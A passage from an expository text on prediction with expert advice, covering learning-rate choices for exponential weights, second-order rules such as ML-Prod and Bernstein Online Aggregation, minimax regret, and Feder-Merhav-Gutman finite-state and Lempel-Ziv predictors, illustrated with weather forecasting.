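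A plot of the weights over time, with one line per forecaster, shows both mistakes. If the rate is too low, the lines stay in a narrow band around 1/N for hundreds of rounds, even after the forecasters' total losses have clearly separated. On the steady sequence with η = 0.01, the better forecaster's weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.15 over 1,000 rounds. Equally good forecasters should also produce flat lines, so the selector has to look at the losses as well.

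If the rate is too high, a plot of the weights has one line near 1 and the others near 0, and the leading line collapses after a single bad round. On the alternating weather with η = 10, the two lines swap between 0.007 and 0.993 every day. One round can change the ratio of two weights by a factor of at most exp(η), which is 1.15 at η = 0.136, 2.7 at η = 1, and about 22,000 at η = 10. A selector who knows how much one bad forecast should count can use this bound to check a rate before running anything.

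### When the number of rounds is unknown

The formula for η contains T, but a weather office doesn't plan to stop forecasting on a fixed date. One remedy is to guess T and double the guess each time it runs out. The selector sets η for one round, then restarts with equal weights and an η set for two rounds, then four, and so on. The bounds for these periods form a geometric series whose sum is at most 3.41 times the bound for a known T. For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 116 instead of 33.9. The selector also discards everything it has learned at each of the nine restarts, so a plot of the weights shows a sawtooth.

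A learning rate that falls smoothly avoids the restarts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use η(t) = √(8 ln N / t) in round t. For ten forecasters, this rate starts at 4.3 and falls to 0.136 by round 1,000. In each round the selector applies the current rate to each forecaster's total loss, so early losses do not keep the excessive influence they had when the rate was high. The regret bound holds at every T and is about twice the bound for a known horizon, or 68.4 in the example.

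A slightly lower rate has a better guarantee. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, uses rates of the form c√(ln N / t) and cites a proof that c = 2 is a good choice for the worst case. A sharper analysis gives a bound of √(T ln N) for c = 2, or 48.0 in the example. According to *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, this was still the best guarantee known in 2022 for a general pool and an unknown horizon, and it is √2 times the known-horizon bound.

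### When the range of the losses is unknown

If losses lie between 0 and M, the selector can divide them all by M, which is the same as dividing η by M. The bound is then M√((T/2) ln N), which is a fairly weak guarantee for squared errors in temperature. If errors can reach 10 degrees, M is 100 and the bound for ten forecasters over 1,000 days is 3,393, or 3.4 squared degrees a day. By comparison, the best single forecaster in a French trial had an average squared error of about 1.9 (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*).

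When nobody knows M beforehand, the selector can estimate it along the way. Pfitzner and colleagues run exponential weights with the rate

η(t) = min(1/B, C√(ln N / V)),

where C is a fixed constant. B is the largest difference so far between two forecasters' losses in the same round, rounded up to a power of two. V adds up, over the past rounds, the variance of the forecasters' losses, computed with the current weights. The rate falls when the forecasters' losses differ a lot and hardly moves when they are similar. Neither T nor M appears, and the price is a factor of less than two in the bound.

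AdaHedge, another of the rules in *From Many Models, One*, also uses the measured spread of the losses instead of the worst case. The proof above uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the effect of this spread by η/8 per round. The actual amount is the weighted average loss plus (1/η) × ln(weighted average of exp(−ηℓᵢ)), which is often far smaller. With two equally weighted forecasters that lose 0.1 and 0.2 and a rate of 1, it is about 0.00125, a hundredth of the bound of 0.125. AdaHedge adds up these actual amounts and sets η to ln N divided by their sum.

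### One rate per forecaster

A single learning rate has to suit the whole pool, even if one forecaster's results vary widely and another's are steady. Newer rules give each forecaster its own rate. They use the *advantage* r of a forecaster in a round, which is the pool's weighted average loss minus the forecaster's own loss. (Pfitzner and colleagues use the opposite sign and call it the excess loss.) Let Rᵢ be the sum of forecaster i's advantages so far and Vᵢ the sum of their squares.

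| Rule | Rate ηᵢ | Weight proportional to | Regret against i grows at most like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Prod | the smaller of ½ and √(ln N / (1 + Vᵢ)) | ηᵢ × running product of (1 + ηᵢr) | √(Vᵢ ln N) |
| ML-Poly | 1/(1 + Vᵢ) | ηᵢ × Rᵢ, or 0 if Rᵢ is negative | √(N Vᵢ ln T) |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 1/√(2.2 Vᵢ) | ηᵢ × exp(ηᵢ × sum of (r − ηᵢr²)) | √Vᵢ, times a factor that depends on N |

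ML-Prod replaces the exponential with the factor 1 + ηr, which is nearly the same when ηr is small. Whenever a forecaster's learning rate changes, the selector raises that forecaster's running product to the power (new rate/old rate), so that old and new rounds count on the same scale.

ML-Poly adds these rates to the simplest Blackwell-type rule, which turned regrets of 3, 1 and −2 into weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Suppose the squared per-round regrets of the first two forecasters sum to 9 and 1. ML-Poly adds 1 to each sum, divides 3 by 10 and 1 by 2, and rescales the results to weights of 0.375 and 0.625. The first forecaster now gets less weight because its regret varied much more from round to round. ML-Poly's regret bound contains √N instead of √(ln N), so it suits small pools better than large ones.

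Bernstein Online Aggregation keeps the exponential function but subtracts ηr² from each advantage r, which lowers the weight of forecasters with erratic results. It requires no prior knowledge of T or the range of the losses, whereas the standard guarantees for ML-Prod and ML-Poly assume losses between 0 and 1. The French weather service, Météo-France, has used Bernstein Online Aggregation for temperature forecasts for several years.

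All three bounds are *second-order*, meaning that they depend on the squares of the losses or advantages and not on the number of rounds alone. An older, simpler bound depends on the best forecaster's total loss L\*. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the selector knows L\* in advance and sets η accordingly, the regret is at most √(2L\* ln N) + ln N. With ten forecasters and L\* = 50, this bound is 17.5, about half the general bound for 1,000 rounds. If one forecaster makes no errors, the bound is 2.3, however long the series is.

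Second-order bounds do well on a wider range of easy data. Suppose one forecaster has an expected loss at least δ below everyone else's in every round, although its loss need not be small. Let q be the weight that the selector has placed on the others. The forecaster's expected advantage over the pool is then at least δq, while its squared advantage is at most q on average. Summed over all rounds, V is therefore at most R/δ in expectation, where R is the regret. Putting this into a bound of the form R ≤ c√(V ln N) and solving for R gives

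R ≤ c²(ln N)/δ.

The bound no longer depends on T, so the regret stops growing once the weights have settled. For ten forecasters and δ = 0.05, (ln N)/δ is 46. This is worse than the plain bound of 33.9 over 1,000 rounds, but over a million rounds the plain bound is 1,073. The gain is therefore largest for long series with a lasting difference between forecasters.

Pfitzner and colleagues argue that such data are more realistic for weather, since the atmosphere is not adversarial. Even so, exponential weights with the adaptive rate beat both ML-Prod and ML-Poly in their trial, so a better bound is not enough reason to prefer a rule.

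### Following the perturbed leader

Hannan's rule, which game theorists and computer scientists now study as *following the perturbed leader*, can reproduce exponential weights exactly. For each forecaster i, the selector draws a number U between 0 and 1, computes G = −ln(−ln U), and subtracts G/η from the forecaster's total loss Lᵢ. It then follows the forecaster with the lowest result. The probability of following forecaster i is proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), so the expected regret is also the same. Perturbation is mainly useful when there are too many options to list, such as all the routes through a road network. With suitable noise on each road segment, the selector needs only a program that finds the shortest route, and never computes a weight for each route.

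### How much better any rule could be

For large pools and long series, no rule can guarantee a regret below √((T/2) ln N). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a short argument using coin tosses. Suppose a fair coin decides, for every forecaster and every round, whether the loss is 0 or 1. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every selector has an expected total loss of T/2. The best of the N forecasters in hindsight does better by luck. Each forecaster's total has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the lowest of N independent totals lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean when N is large. The average regret is therefore about √((T/2) ln N), and at least one table of losses must produce a regret at least as large as the average.

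The bounds match exactly only when N and T are both large. For ten forecasters, the lowest total is only about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. After 1,000 rounds, this gives a lower bound of 24.3, compared with the upper bound of 33.9. The coin argument doesn't determine where the true limit lies between these bounds. It also assumes a loss such as zero-one or absolute loss. For mixable losses, which include squared loss on a bounded range, a blend can do much better.

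The *minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave an optimal rule for absolute loss in the 1990s. It works backwards from the last round and, for every possible set of totals, computes how low the best forecaster's final loss would be on average against the hardest opponent. This takes too much computation for all but small problems. Thomas Cover had found in the 1960s that, when the forecasters are "always rain" and "always dry", the minimax regret over T rounds is the expected distance between the number of heads in T fair tosses and T/2. For 1,000 rounds, this is 12.6.

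The next steps took about fifty years. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, solved the case of three forecasters for a series that ends after each round with a fixed small probability. They conjectured that the hardest opponent always uses a "comb", which ranks the forecasters by their record and lets either those in odd places or those in even places gain, with equal chance. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, proved this for four forecasters. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, solved the case of five forecasters with a known number of rounds. They found that the hardest opponent there separates the forecasters in first and third place from the other three, instead of using the comb.

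For a long series with a known number of rounds, the solved cases are:

| Forecasters | Minimax regret divided by √T | For 1,000 rounds | Exponential weights bound for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 0.532 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 21.9 | 28.4 |

Some of this gap is real. Calder and Drenska (2026) note in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* that no version of exponential weights reaches the minimax value for small pools. For five forecasters, the gap is at most 6.5 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.0065 a round, which few users would notice.

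The exact minimax regret is unknown for six or more forecasters. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved that no single pattern based on the forecasters' ranks is always the hardest in these cases, so the method that worked for five can't simply be extended. In the version with a random end, they place the minimax regret for six forecasters between 0.615/√δ and 0.706/√δ, where δ here is the chance that the series ends after a given round.

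An *anytime* rule is harder to design because its guarantee must hold at every round without knowledge of T. In *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020) showed that the best possible guarantee for two forecasters is γ√t/2 at every round t, with γ about 1.307. After 1,000 rounds that is 20.7, which is 64% higher than the 12.6 possible when the horizon is known.

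The extra factor of √2 in the regret bound for an unknown horizon disappears in the limit of many forecasters. Calder and Drenska report a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret at every round t is at most √((t/2) ln N) times a factor that tends to 1 as the number of forecasters N grows. The excess over 1 shrinks only like √(ln ln N / ln N), though, which is still 0.53 for a thousand forecasters and 0.44 for a million. For pools of ordinary size, the result therefore does not yet show that the smoothly falling rate is far from the best choice.

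## Building the pool from memory rules: Feder, Merhav and Gutman

The rules so far need a pool of forecasters. A selector who has only a record of past outcomes, such as a list of wet and dry days, must build the pool from that record. The pool can include memory rules such as "tomorrow will be like today" and "dry after two wet days in a row". In 1992, Feder and colleagues asked how few errors such rules can make on a given sequence, and how a selector can match the best of them without running them all. They use binary outcomes and zero-one loss.

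### Forecasters with a finite memory

A *finite-state predictor* is a forecaster whose whole memory is one of S *states*. A fixed table gives the next state for each combination of current state and new outcome, and a second table gives the forecast in each state. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" needs two states, and a rule that depends on the day of the week needs seven. Two states can also track whether the number of wet days so far is even or odd, which depends on every outcome since the first day.

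In a *Markov predictor* of order k, the state is the last k outcomes, so there are 2^k states. The even-or-odd rule is not a Markov predictor of any order.

Once the outcomes are known, it is easy to find the best forecasts for a given table of states. Let N(s, 0) and N(s, 1) count how often a 0 and a 1 followed state s. The best constant forecast in s is the commoner of the two, and the number of errors over all rounds is

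sum over all states s of min(N(s, 0), N(s, 1)).

The six days of the rain example were wet, dry, wet, wet, dry, wet. Suppose this three-day pattern repeats forever. A predictor without memory does best by predicting "wet" every day, and it errs on one day in three. One day of memory doesn't help, because wet and dry days are equally common after a wet day. With two days of memory, the predictor never errs once it has seen the first two days.

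The *finite-state predictability* of an infinite sequence is the lowest long-run error fraction that any finite-state predictor achieves on it. The definition takes the best error fraction with S states over the first T outcomes, lets T grow without limit, and only then lets S grow. (If the fraction keeps fluctuating as T grows, the definition uses the highest level to which it keeps returning.) T must grow first because a machine with as many states as outcomes could store the whole sequence and never err. Finite-state predictability ranges from 0, for a perfectly predictable sequence, to ½. Merhav and Feder's survey connects it with the probabilistic approach. If a stationary ergodic process produces the sequence, meaning roughly that the process's statistics don't change over time and one long run reveals them all, the finite-state predictability almost surely equals the error rate of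 the best predictor that knows the process.

When the number of states S is small, exponential weights already solve the selector's problem. There are S^(2S) tables of next states and 2^S ways to attach forecasts to the states, which makes 1,048,576 forecasters for four states. A computer can easily run that many, and over 10,000 rounds the bound on the regret against the best of them is 263, or 0.026 a round. With ten states there are about 10²³ forecasters, too many for any computer to run, but Feder and colleagues' method works without listing them.

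### The rule for a single state

With one state there are only two forecasters, "always 0" and "always 1", and the better one is wrong whenever the less common outcome occurs. Following the leader means forecasting whichever outcome has been more common so far, with a coin toss when the counts are level. This fails on 0101… much as it did on the alternating weather, because it is wrong on half of the odd days and every even day, or 75% of the time.

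The sudden jump at equal counts causes this, and Feder and colleagues replace it with a slope:

1. After t outcomes, estimate the chance of a 1 as (number of ones + 1)/(t + 2).
2. If the estimate is more than ε above ½, forecast 1. If it is more than ε below ½, forecast 0.
3. In between, forecast 1 with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at ½ − ε to 1 at ½ + ε.
4. Let the band shrink as ε = 1/(2√(t + 2)).

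The steps reduce to a single formula. If one outcome leads the other by d, the selector forecasts the leading outcome with probability

½ + d/(2√(t + 2)),

or with certainty once d reaches √(t + 2). After 100 days of which 54 were wet, d is 8 and the selector says "wet" with probability 0.896.

Over T rounds, the expected fraction of errors exceeds that of the better constant forecast by at most

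√(T + 1)/T + 1/(2T).

Over 10,000 rounds, this is about one percentage point, or 100.5 errors. On the sequence 0101… over 10,000 days, the expected number of errors is 5,049, compared with 7,500 for following the leader.

The proof directly finds the worst sequence among all those with the same count of zeros and the same count of ones. The lead is the gap between the two running counts. Wherever the lead rises by one and then immediately falls, swapping those two outcomes makes it fall and then rise. The swap leaves the final counts unchanged and never lowers the expected number of errors. After enough swaps the lead alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as possible, so the worst sequence is 0101…01 followed by a run of the more common outcome. Over 10,000 rounds the regret on the worst such sequence is about 74, so the bound of 100.5 is a little loose. Reversing the swaps gives the best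 sequence, and even there the expected number of errors is at least that of the better constant forecast.

A selector who knows the number of rounds can do better. Bhatt's *Universal Prediction of m−ary Sequences* restates Thomas Cover's optimal rule, in which the selector tosses a fair coin for every round after the current one, adds the results to the past outcomes, and forecasts the majority of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 days and wet days lead by 10 after the first 500. For day 501, the selector tosses 499 coins, which leave wet days ahead with probability 0.673, so Cover's rule forecasts "wet" with that probability. Feder and colleagues' rule does so with probability 0.723. If wet days lead by 10 after 990 days, nine coins can't overturn the lead, so Cover's rule is certain to forecast "wet". Feder and colleagues' rule, which doesn't use the number of rounds, still does so with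 probability only 0.659. Cover's rule achieves the minimax regret, which is about 40 over 10,000 rounds.

Even this optimal regret grows like √T, largely because the best constant forecast jumps when the two outcomes have occurred equally often. Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, study losses for which the best constant forecast moves smoothly as outcomes arrive. For these losses, the selector can use the forecast that would have been best so far, without randomising. If adding round t's outcome to the record changes that forecast's loss on the outcome by at most K/t, total regret is at most K(ln T + 1). For squared loss on binary outcomes, the forecast is the fraction of ones so far and K is 2, so regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 20.4.

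### One counter for each state

Next, fix a table with S states. The selector keeps a separate pair of counts for each state and applies the single-state rule in whichever state is current, as if the days on which that state occurred were a sequence of their own. The excess errors of the S separate rules add up, and the sum is largest when all states occur equally often. The total excess fraction is then at most

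√(S(T + S))/T + S/(2T).

For Markov predictors this gives:

| Days of memory | States | Excess, 10,000 rounds | Excess, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.387 | 0.033 |

Longer memory can lower but never raise the errors of the best predictor in hindsight, because splitting a state in two never raises the sum of the rarer counts. But each extra state weakens the selector's guarantee, because its pair of counts starts from zero. With ten days of memory and 10,000 rounds, each state occurs about ten times on average, and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

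This method matches the best forecasts for one given table. To match every table with S states at once, the selector could run all S^(2S) machines side by side and treat the list of their current states as one large state. Feder and colleagues use this construction only to show that a universal rule exists. For four states, the list has 65,536 entries, each with four possible values, and the selector would need a pair of counts for every combination that occurs.

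### How much memory replaces any machine

A much simpler route uses only Markov predictors. The paper's second theorem states that, on every sequence of any length, the error fraction of the best Markov predictor of order k exceeds that of the best S-state machine by at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1))).

Since the bound tends to zero as k grows, the Markov predictors alone reach the finite-state predictability. Merhav and Feder point out in their survey that this would be unsurprising for many random processes, where the influence of the distant past fades. That influence need not fade in an individual sequence.

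The proof compares the machine with a Markov predictor of order j that also knows the machine's state j rounds ago. That old state and the last j outcomes determine the machine's current state, so the informed predictor does at least as well as the machine. The old state is one of S states, so it contains at most log₂ S bits of information. For j = 0, 1, …, k, the gains from knowing it, in bits per round, add up to the information it contains about the next k + 1 outcomes. Their sum is therefore at most log₂ S, and their average is at most log₂ S/(k + 1). By Pinsker's inequality, a gain of b bits per round can lower the error fraction by at most √(b ln 2/2). Putting the average gain into this formula gives the theorem, because the predictor of order k is at least as good as those of lower order.

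The bound guarantees that a Markov predictor comes within 0.05 of any four-state machine only when its order k is at least 277, which means about 2 × 10⁸³ states. For a gap of 0.1, k must be at least 69, and for a gap of 0.2, at least 17.

Ordinary patterns need much less memory than the theorem's guarantee requires. Suppose that wet spells always last an even number of days, and that after a dry day or a completed pair of wet days there is a 30% chance that a new pair begins. A two-state machine that tracks whether a pair is half finished errs on 23.1% of days in the long run. A Markov predictor errs on 32.3% with one day of memory, 30.0% with two and 25.8% with three, which is within 0.03 of the machine's rate. For two states and a gap of 0.05, the theorem's guarantee would require 138 days of memory. A Markov predictor can't tell whether a pair is half finished only when every day in its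 memory is wet, and long wet spells are rare here.

### Letting the memory grow

A selector who stops at order k may miss a pattern that depends on the last k + 1 days. Feder and colleagues therefore raise the order as the record gets longer. The selector uses order k for a block of at least α × 2^k rounds, where α grows slowly from block to block, and then starts new counts at order k + 1. The number of rounds per state keeps increasing, so the extra error from filling the counts shrinks to zero, while k grows like the logarithm of t. On every sequence, the gap between this rule's error fraction and that of any given finite-state predictor shrinks to zero or below, and the selector never has to choose S.

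The margin shrinks to zero very slowly, because k can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a million rounds, the best fixed order against four-state machines is k = 10. The two bounds then add up to 0.28, of which 0.25 is the allowance for limited memory. Exponential weights over all 1,048,576 four-state forecasters has a bound of 0.0026 for the same number of rounds. Listing the machines is therefore the better choice for a selector who believes that a small machine describes the sequence. The Markov method is useful when nobody knows how much memory the sequence needs.

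For a record of a few thousand outcomes, a small pool is a sensible compromise. The selector runs one set of counts for each order from 0 to 6 and uses exponential weights to choose among the seven forecasters. Over 10,000 rounds, not knowing the right order adds at most √(5,000 × ln 7), or 99 errors, which raises the excess in the table above by about one percentage point. These seven forecasters can also be part of a pool that contains people and physical models.

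### The Lempel-Ziv predictor

The second universal method in the 1992 paper sets the memory length from the data. It uses a step from the compression algorithm that Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1978, which cuts a sequence into *phrases*, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase. For example, it cuts the eleven outcomes 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1, 0100. The first phrase is 0. The next outcome is also 0, which is already a phrase, so the second phrase continues to 01.

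(This is Feder and colleagues' own example, although the sequence as printed, 001010100, is two outcomes shorter than the phrases listed with it.)

The phrases form a tree that starts with two leaves, 0 and 1. Each phrase follows a path from the root to a leaf, and that leaf then splits in two. If every leaf has the same weight, the share of leaves under a branch estimates its probability.

| Phrase just completed | Leaves of the tree | Estimated chance that the next phrase starts with 0 |
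|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 00, 01, 1 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 00, 010, 011, 1 | 3/4 |
| 010 | 00, 0100, 0101, 011, 1 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 00, 0100, 0101, 011, 10, 11 | 4/6 |
| 0100 | 00, 01000, 01001, 0101, 011, 10, 11 | 5/7 |

Within a phrase, the estimated chance of a 1 is the share of the leaves below the current point that are reached by a 1 next. On the ninth day, for example, the phrase so far is 0. Four leaves lie below 0, and three of them start with 01, so the estimated chance of a 1 is 3/4.

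The same numbers can be computed by counting outcomes separately in each *context*, which is the part of the current phrase seen so far. Each context has one count for each of the two outcomes. The estimated chance of an outcome is its count plus one, divided by the context's total count plus two, as in the single-state rule. The selector then applies the sloping band, replacing t with the number of earlier visits to the context.

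| Day | Context | Estimated chance of 0 | Chance of forecasting 0 | Outcome | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | none | 2/3 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | none | 3/4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 01 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | none | 4/5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | none | 4/6 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
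| 9 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 01 | 2/3 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 010 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The expected total is 3.7 errors, against 4 for "always 0" and 5.5 for coin tosses.

The method has an obvious weakness, which is that the context goes back to nothing at the start of every phrase, whatever came before. The proof that this doesn't matter in the long run counts phrases. If there are c phrases, at most k × c outcomes fall in contexts shorter than k, and half of those may be errors. In contexts of length k or more, the selector has at least as much information as a Markov predictor of order k. The total excess over that predictor is therefore at most about

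kc/(2T) + √(c/T).

Since c is at most of order T/log T, both terms go to zero on every sequence, but the second, √(c/T), can shrink as slowly as 1/√(log T). For a sequence that the algorithm can't compress, c is about 62,700 after a million rounds and √(c/T) is 0.25. After a trillion rounds it is still 0.17. Repetitive sequences have longer phrases, which makes √(c/T) much smaller. If the same outcome occurs a million times, there are only about 1,414 phrases and √(c/T) is 0.04.

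J. S. Vitter and P. Krishnan independently proposed the same algorithm for fetching pages into a computer's fast memory before a program requests them, though their analysis assumed a random source. *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* (Sagan and Weissman, 2024) defines a family of such estimates, in which the "plus one" is one of many possible starting counts. They also mention an earlier comparison of tree-based predictors on training and test data, in which the Lempel-Ziv predictor was not the best overall but beat all the others at classifying proteins. Because the Lempel-Ziv predictor's guarantee is weak at realistic lengths, a selector should treat it as one more member of the pool.

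### Predictability and compressibility

A sequence with a pattern is easier both to predict and to compress. Let ρ be the *finite-state compressibility*, the number of bits per outcome that the best finite-state compressor needs in the long run, and let π be the finite-state predictability. Feder and colleagues show that

h⁻¹(ρ) ≤ π ≤ ρ/2,

where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability a, and h⁻¹ is its inverse between 0 and ½.

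Both inequalities come from comparing errors and bits at each state of a machine. If the rarer outcome follows a state with frequency a, the best forecast there errs with frequency a, and the best code for that state needs h(a) bits per outcome. The upper bound holds because h(a) is at least 2a when a is at most ½, so the number of bits is at least twice the number of errors. The lower bound holds because h is concave, so the average entropy over all states is at most the entropy of the average error rate.

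A sequence with ρ = 0.5 compresses to half its length, and the best predictor's error fraction on it lies between 0.11 and 0.25. At the lower end, the best forecast is wrong 11% of the time in every state. At the upper end, half of the outcomes are perfectly predictable and the other half are like coin tosses, so the best predictor makes more than twice as many errors.

The bounds meet only at the extremes. A sequence is perfectly predictable exactly when its compressed length per outcome tends to zero, and totally unpredictable exactly when no finite-state compressor can shorten it. A selector can therefore compress a record to get a rough idea of its predictability before building any memory rules. If a long record of wet and dry days needs 0.9 bits a day after compression, every finite-state predictor will err on at least about 32% of days. Short records compress badly whatever their pattern,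 so this check can make them look less predictable than they are.

The number of phrases, c, gives a good estimate of the compressibility ρ, which is c log₂ c/T. It can't give the predictability, because ρ does not determine it. The 1992 paper left open whether some other simple quantity could.

### Selectors with limited memory and growing contexts

All of these rules keep counts, which need more memory as they grow without limit. Dar and Feder (2011), in *Finite-Memory Prediction as Well as the Empirical Mean*, limit the selector itself to k states (here k is a number of states, not an order). Outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the benchmark is the best constant forecast in hindsight, which is the mean of the sequence.

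With one state, the selector does best to forecast ½ every time, and its worst regret is 0.25 a round. The best two-state machine forecasts 3/8 or 5/8, moving up only after an outcome of at least 3/4 and down only after one below 1/4. Its worst regret is (3/8)², or 0.14, which occurs, for example, when every outcome is 0 and the machine keeps forecasting 3/8. Three states lower the worst regret to 0.108. These regrets are per round and don't shrink as the series gets longer, so no machine of fixed size is a no-regret rule. The worst regret of any k-state machine is at least of order k^(−2/3), which means that cutting it to a quarter takes about eight times as many states.

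Ziv and Merhav, in *On Context-Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, instead let the reference predictors grow with the series. In a *context tree*, the length of the memory depends on recent outcomes. For example, the forecast may use the last five days after a wet spell but only the last day after a dry one, which saves states for the patterns that occur often. If the best tree in hindsight may have S contexts after T rounds, a selector can match it uniformly on all sequences if and only if S/T tends to zero. When S is a fixed fraction a of T, for any selector there are sequences on which the best tree makes no errors but the selector makes at least aT/2 errors in expectation.

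Feder, Merhav and Gutman's selector lengthens a context only when the longer string has occurred at least M times and the shorter one has served as a context at least M times. With S contexts and T rounds, the best M is of order (T/S)^(2/3), which gives an excess error of order (S/T)^(1/3). For 100 contexts and 100,000 rounds, M is about 100 and the excess is of order 0.1. Running exponential weights over all the trees can give a smaller excess, but it requires running every tree in parallel.

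### More than two outcomes

A forecast may also have to name one of m possible outcomes, such as dry, rain or snow. Bhatt extends the single-state rule to this case. The selector gives each outcome a score of 1/m plus the number of times it has occurred divided by √t, where t is the current round. It then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to one. These are the probabilities of forecasting each outcome. Suppose that 45 of the first 100 days were dry, 42 rainy and 13 snowy. On day 101 the selector forecasts "dry" with probability 0.65, "rain" with probability 0.35 and never "snow", whereas exponential weights would give every outcome some probability.

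Bhatt derives the rule from a general scheme called *following the regularised leader*. The selector chooses the probabilities that minimise past loss plus a penalty proportional to their squared distance from equal probabilities. With a different penalty, the same scheme produces exponential weights.

Total regret over T rounds is at most 2√T, however many outcomes are possible. For exponential weights with an unknown number of rounds, the bound is √(T ln m) for m possible outcomes, which is larger than 2√T when m is at least 55. The first bound does not depend on m because, in each round, exactly one constant forecast is right, whereas the forecasters in a general pool can be right or wrong in any combination.

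### Patterns that no finite memory can follow

Finite-state predictors miss some very simple patterns. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, gives the example of the counting sequence, which lists all binary strings of length one, then all those of length two, and so on: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, …. A few lines of code can generate it, but no finite-state compressor can shorten it. By the bounds above, its finite-state predictability is ½, so no finite-state predictor does better on it than random guessing.

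Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, replaces the finite-state machines with a much larger class of forecasters. A *primitive-recursive* forecaster is roughly a program that sets the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts. Such a program always finishes, can look at the entire past, and can generate the counting sequence. A computer can list all these programs, but it can't list exactly the programs that always finish.

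The selector takes the forecasters from this list into the pool one by one. Forecaster number e joins after e(e + 1)/2 rounds, with an initial weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)) and a loss record equal to the selector's own up to that point. From then on, it competes under exponential weights with a falling learning rate. The regret against forecaster e after T rounds is at most

e(e + 1)/2 + √T × (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

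For the forecaster with e = 10 and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 586, or 0.059 per round. For e = 100 it is about 6,000, which is too large to be useful after 10,000 rounds. The selector's regret per round against any fixed forecaster still tends to zero, so in the long run it does at least as well as every finite-state predictor. Leshem also gives a sequence on which all finite-state predictors err half the time, while the selector's error rate tends to zero. The listed programs may take astronomically long to run, so the result concerns what is possible in principle.

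The class can't include every program that always finishes. For any computable selector, some program generates the kind of adversarial sequence that defeats deterministic rules. Allowing for rounding, the selector's expected loss on that sequence is at least a third in every round, while the program makes no errors.

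## Averaging forecasts instead of selecting one

The memory rules above choose at random because they must predict either wet or dry. A selector who can announce a probability or a temperature can average the forecasts instead.

### Convexity

The average does at least as well as a random pick with the same weights if the loss is *convex*, which means that its graph, drawn against the forecast, never rises above the straight line between two of its points. With equal weight on two forecasts, the expected loss of a random pick lies halfway along the line between their two losses, and the loss of the average forecast lies on the graph at or below that point. The same reasoning works for any number of forecasts and any weights pᵢ, and gives Jensen's inequality:

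ℓ(p₁f₁ + … + p_N f_N, y) ≤ p₁ℓ(f₁, y) + … + p_N ℓ(f_N, y).

Regret bounds for the random pick therefore carry over to the average, without the allowance for luck.

Under squared loss, picking one forecast at random by weight has a higher expected loss than using the weighted average forecast, and the difference is exactly the weighted variance of the forecasts. On day 1 of the rain example, with forecasts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a random pick loses 0.31 on average and the average forecast loses 0.25. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the three forecasts. Averaging therefore helps most when the forecasters disagree. Under absolute loss with outcomes of 0 and 1, the loss is linear in the forecast, so averaging removes the randomness of the pick but does not lower the expected loss.

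### One predictor as strong as a whole list

Foster's 1991 paper gives a predictor that does at least as well in squared error as every member of a countable set of predictors, one whose members can be listed, even if the list is endless. This holds for every data sequence, and the paper also gives bounds for finite samples. Foster and Kakade's *Calibration via Regression* places the method among the online variants of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

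A selector can reach the same conclusion with exponential weights. Equal starting weights on an endless list can't add up to one, but weights of 1/(i(i + 1)) for forecaster i do. For squared loss on forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the weighted average with learning rate η = ½ has a regret against forecaster i of at most 2 ln(i(i + 1)). This bound is 9.4 for the tenth forecaster and 55 for the millionth. It doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the bound on regret per round shrinks to zero for every forecaster on the list.

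### Mixable losses and the aggregating algorithm

The √T regret bounds for exponential weights add two terms, (ln N)/η from starting with equal weights and ηT/8 from noise in the losses. Under squared loss, averaging the forecasts can remove the second term, which leaves a bound that stays constant as T grows.

Define the *mix loss* of a round, for outcome y, as

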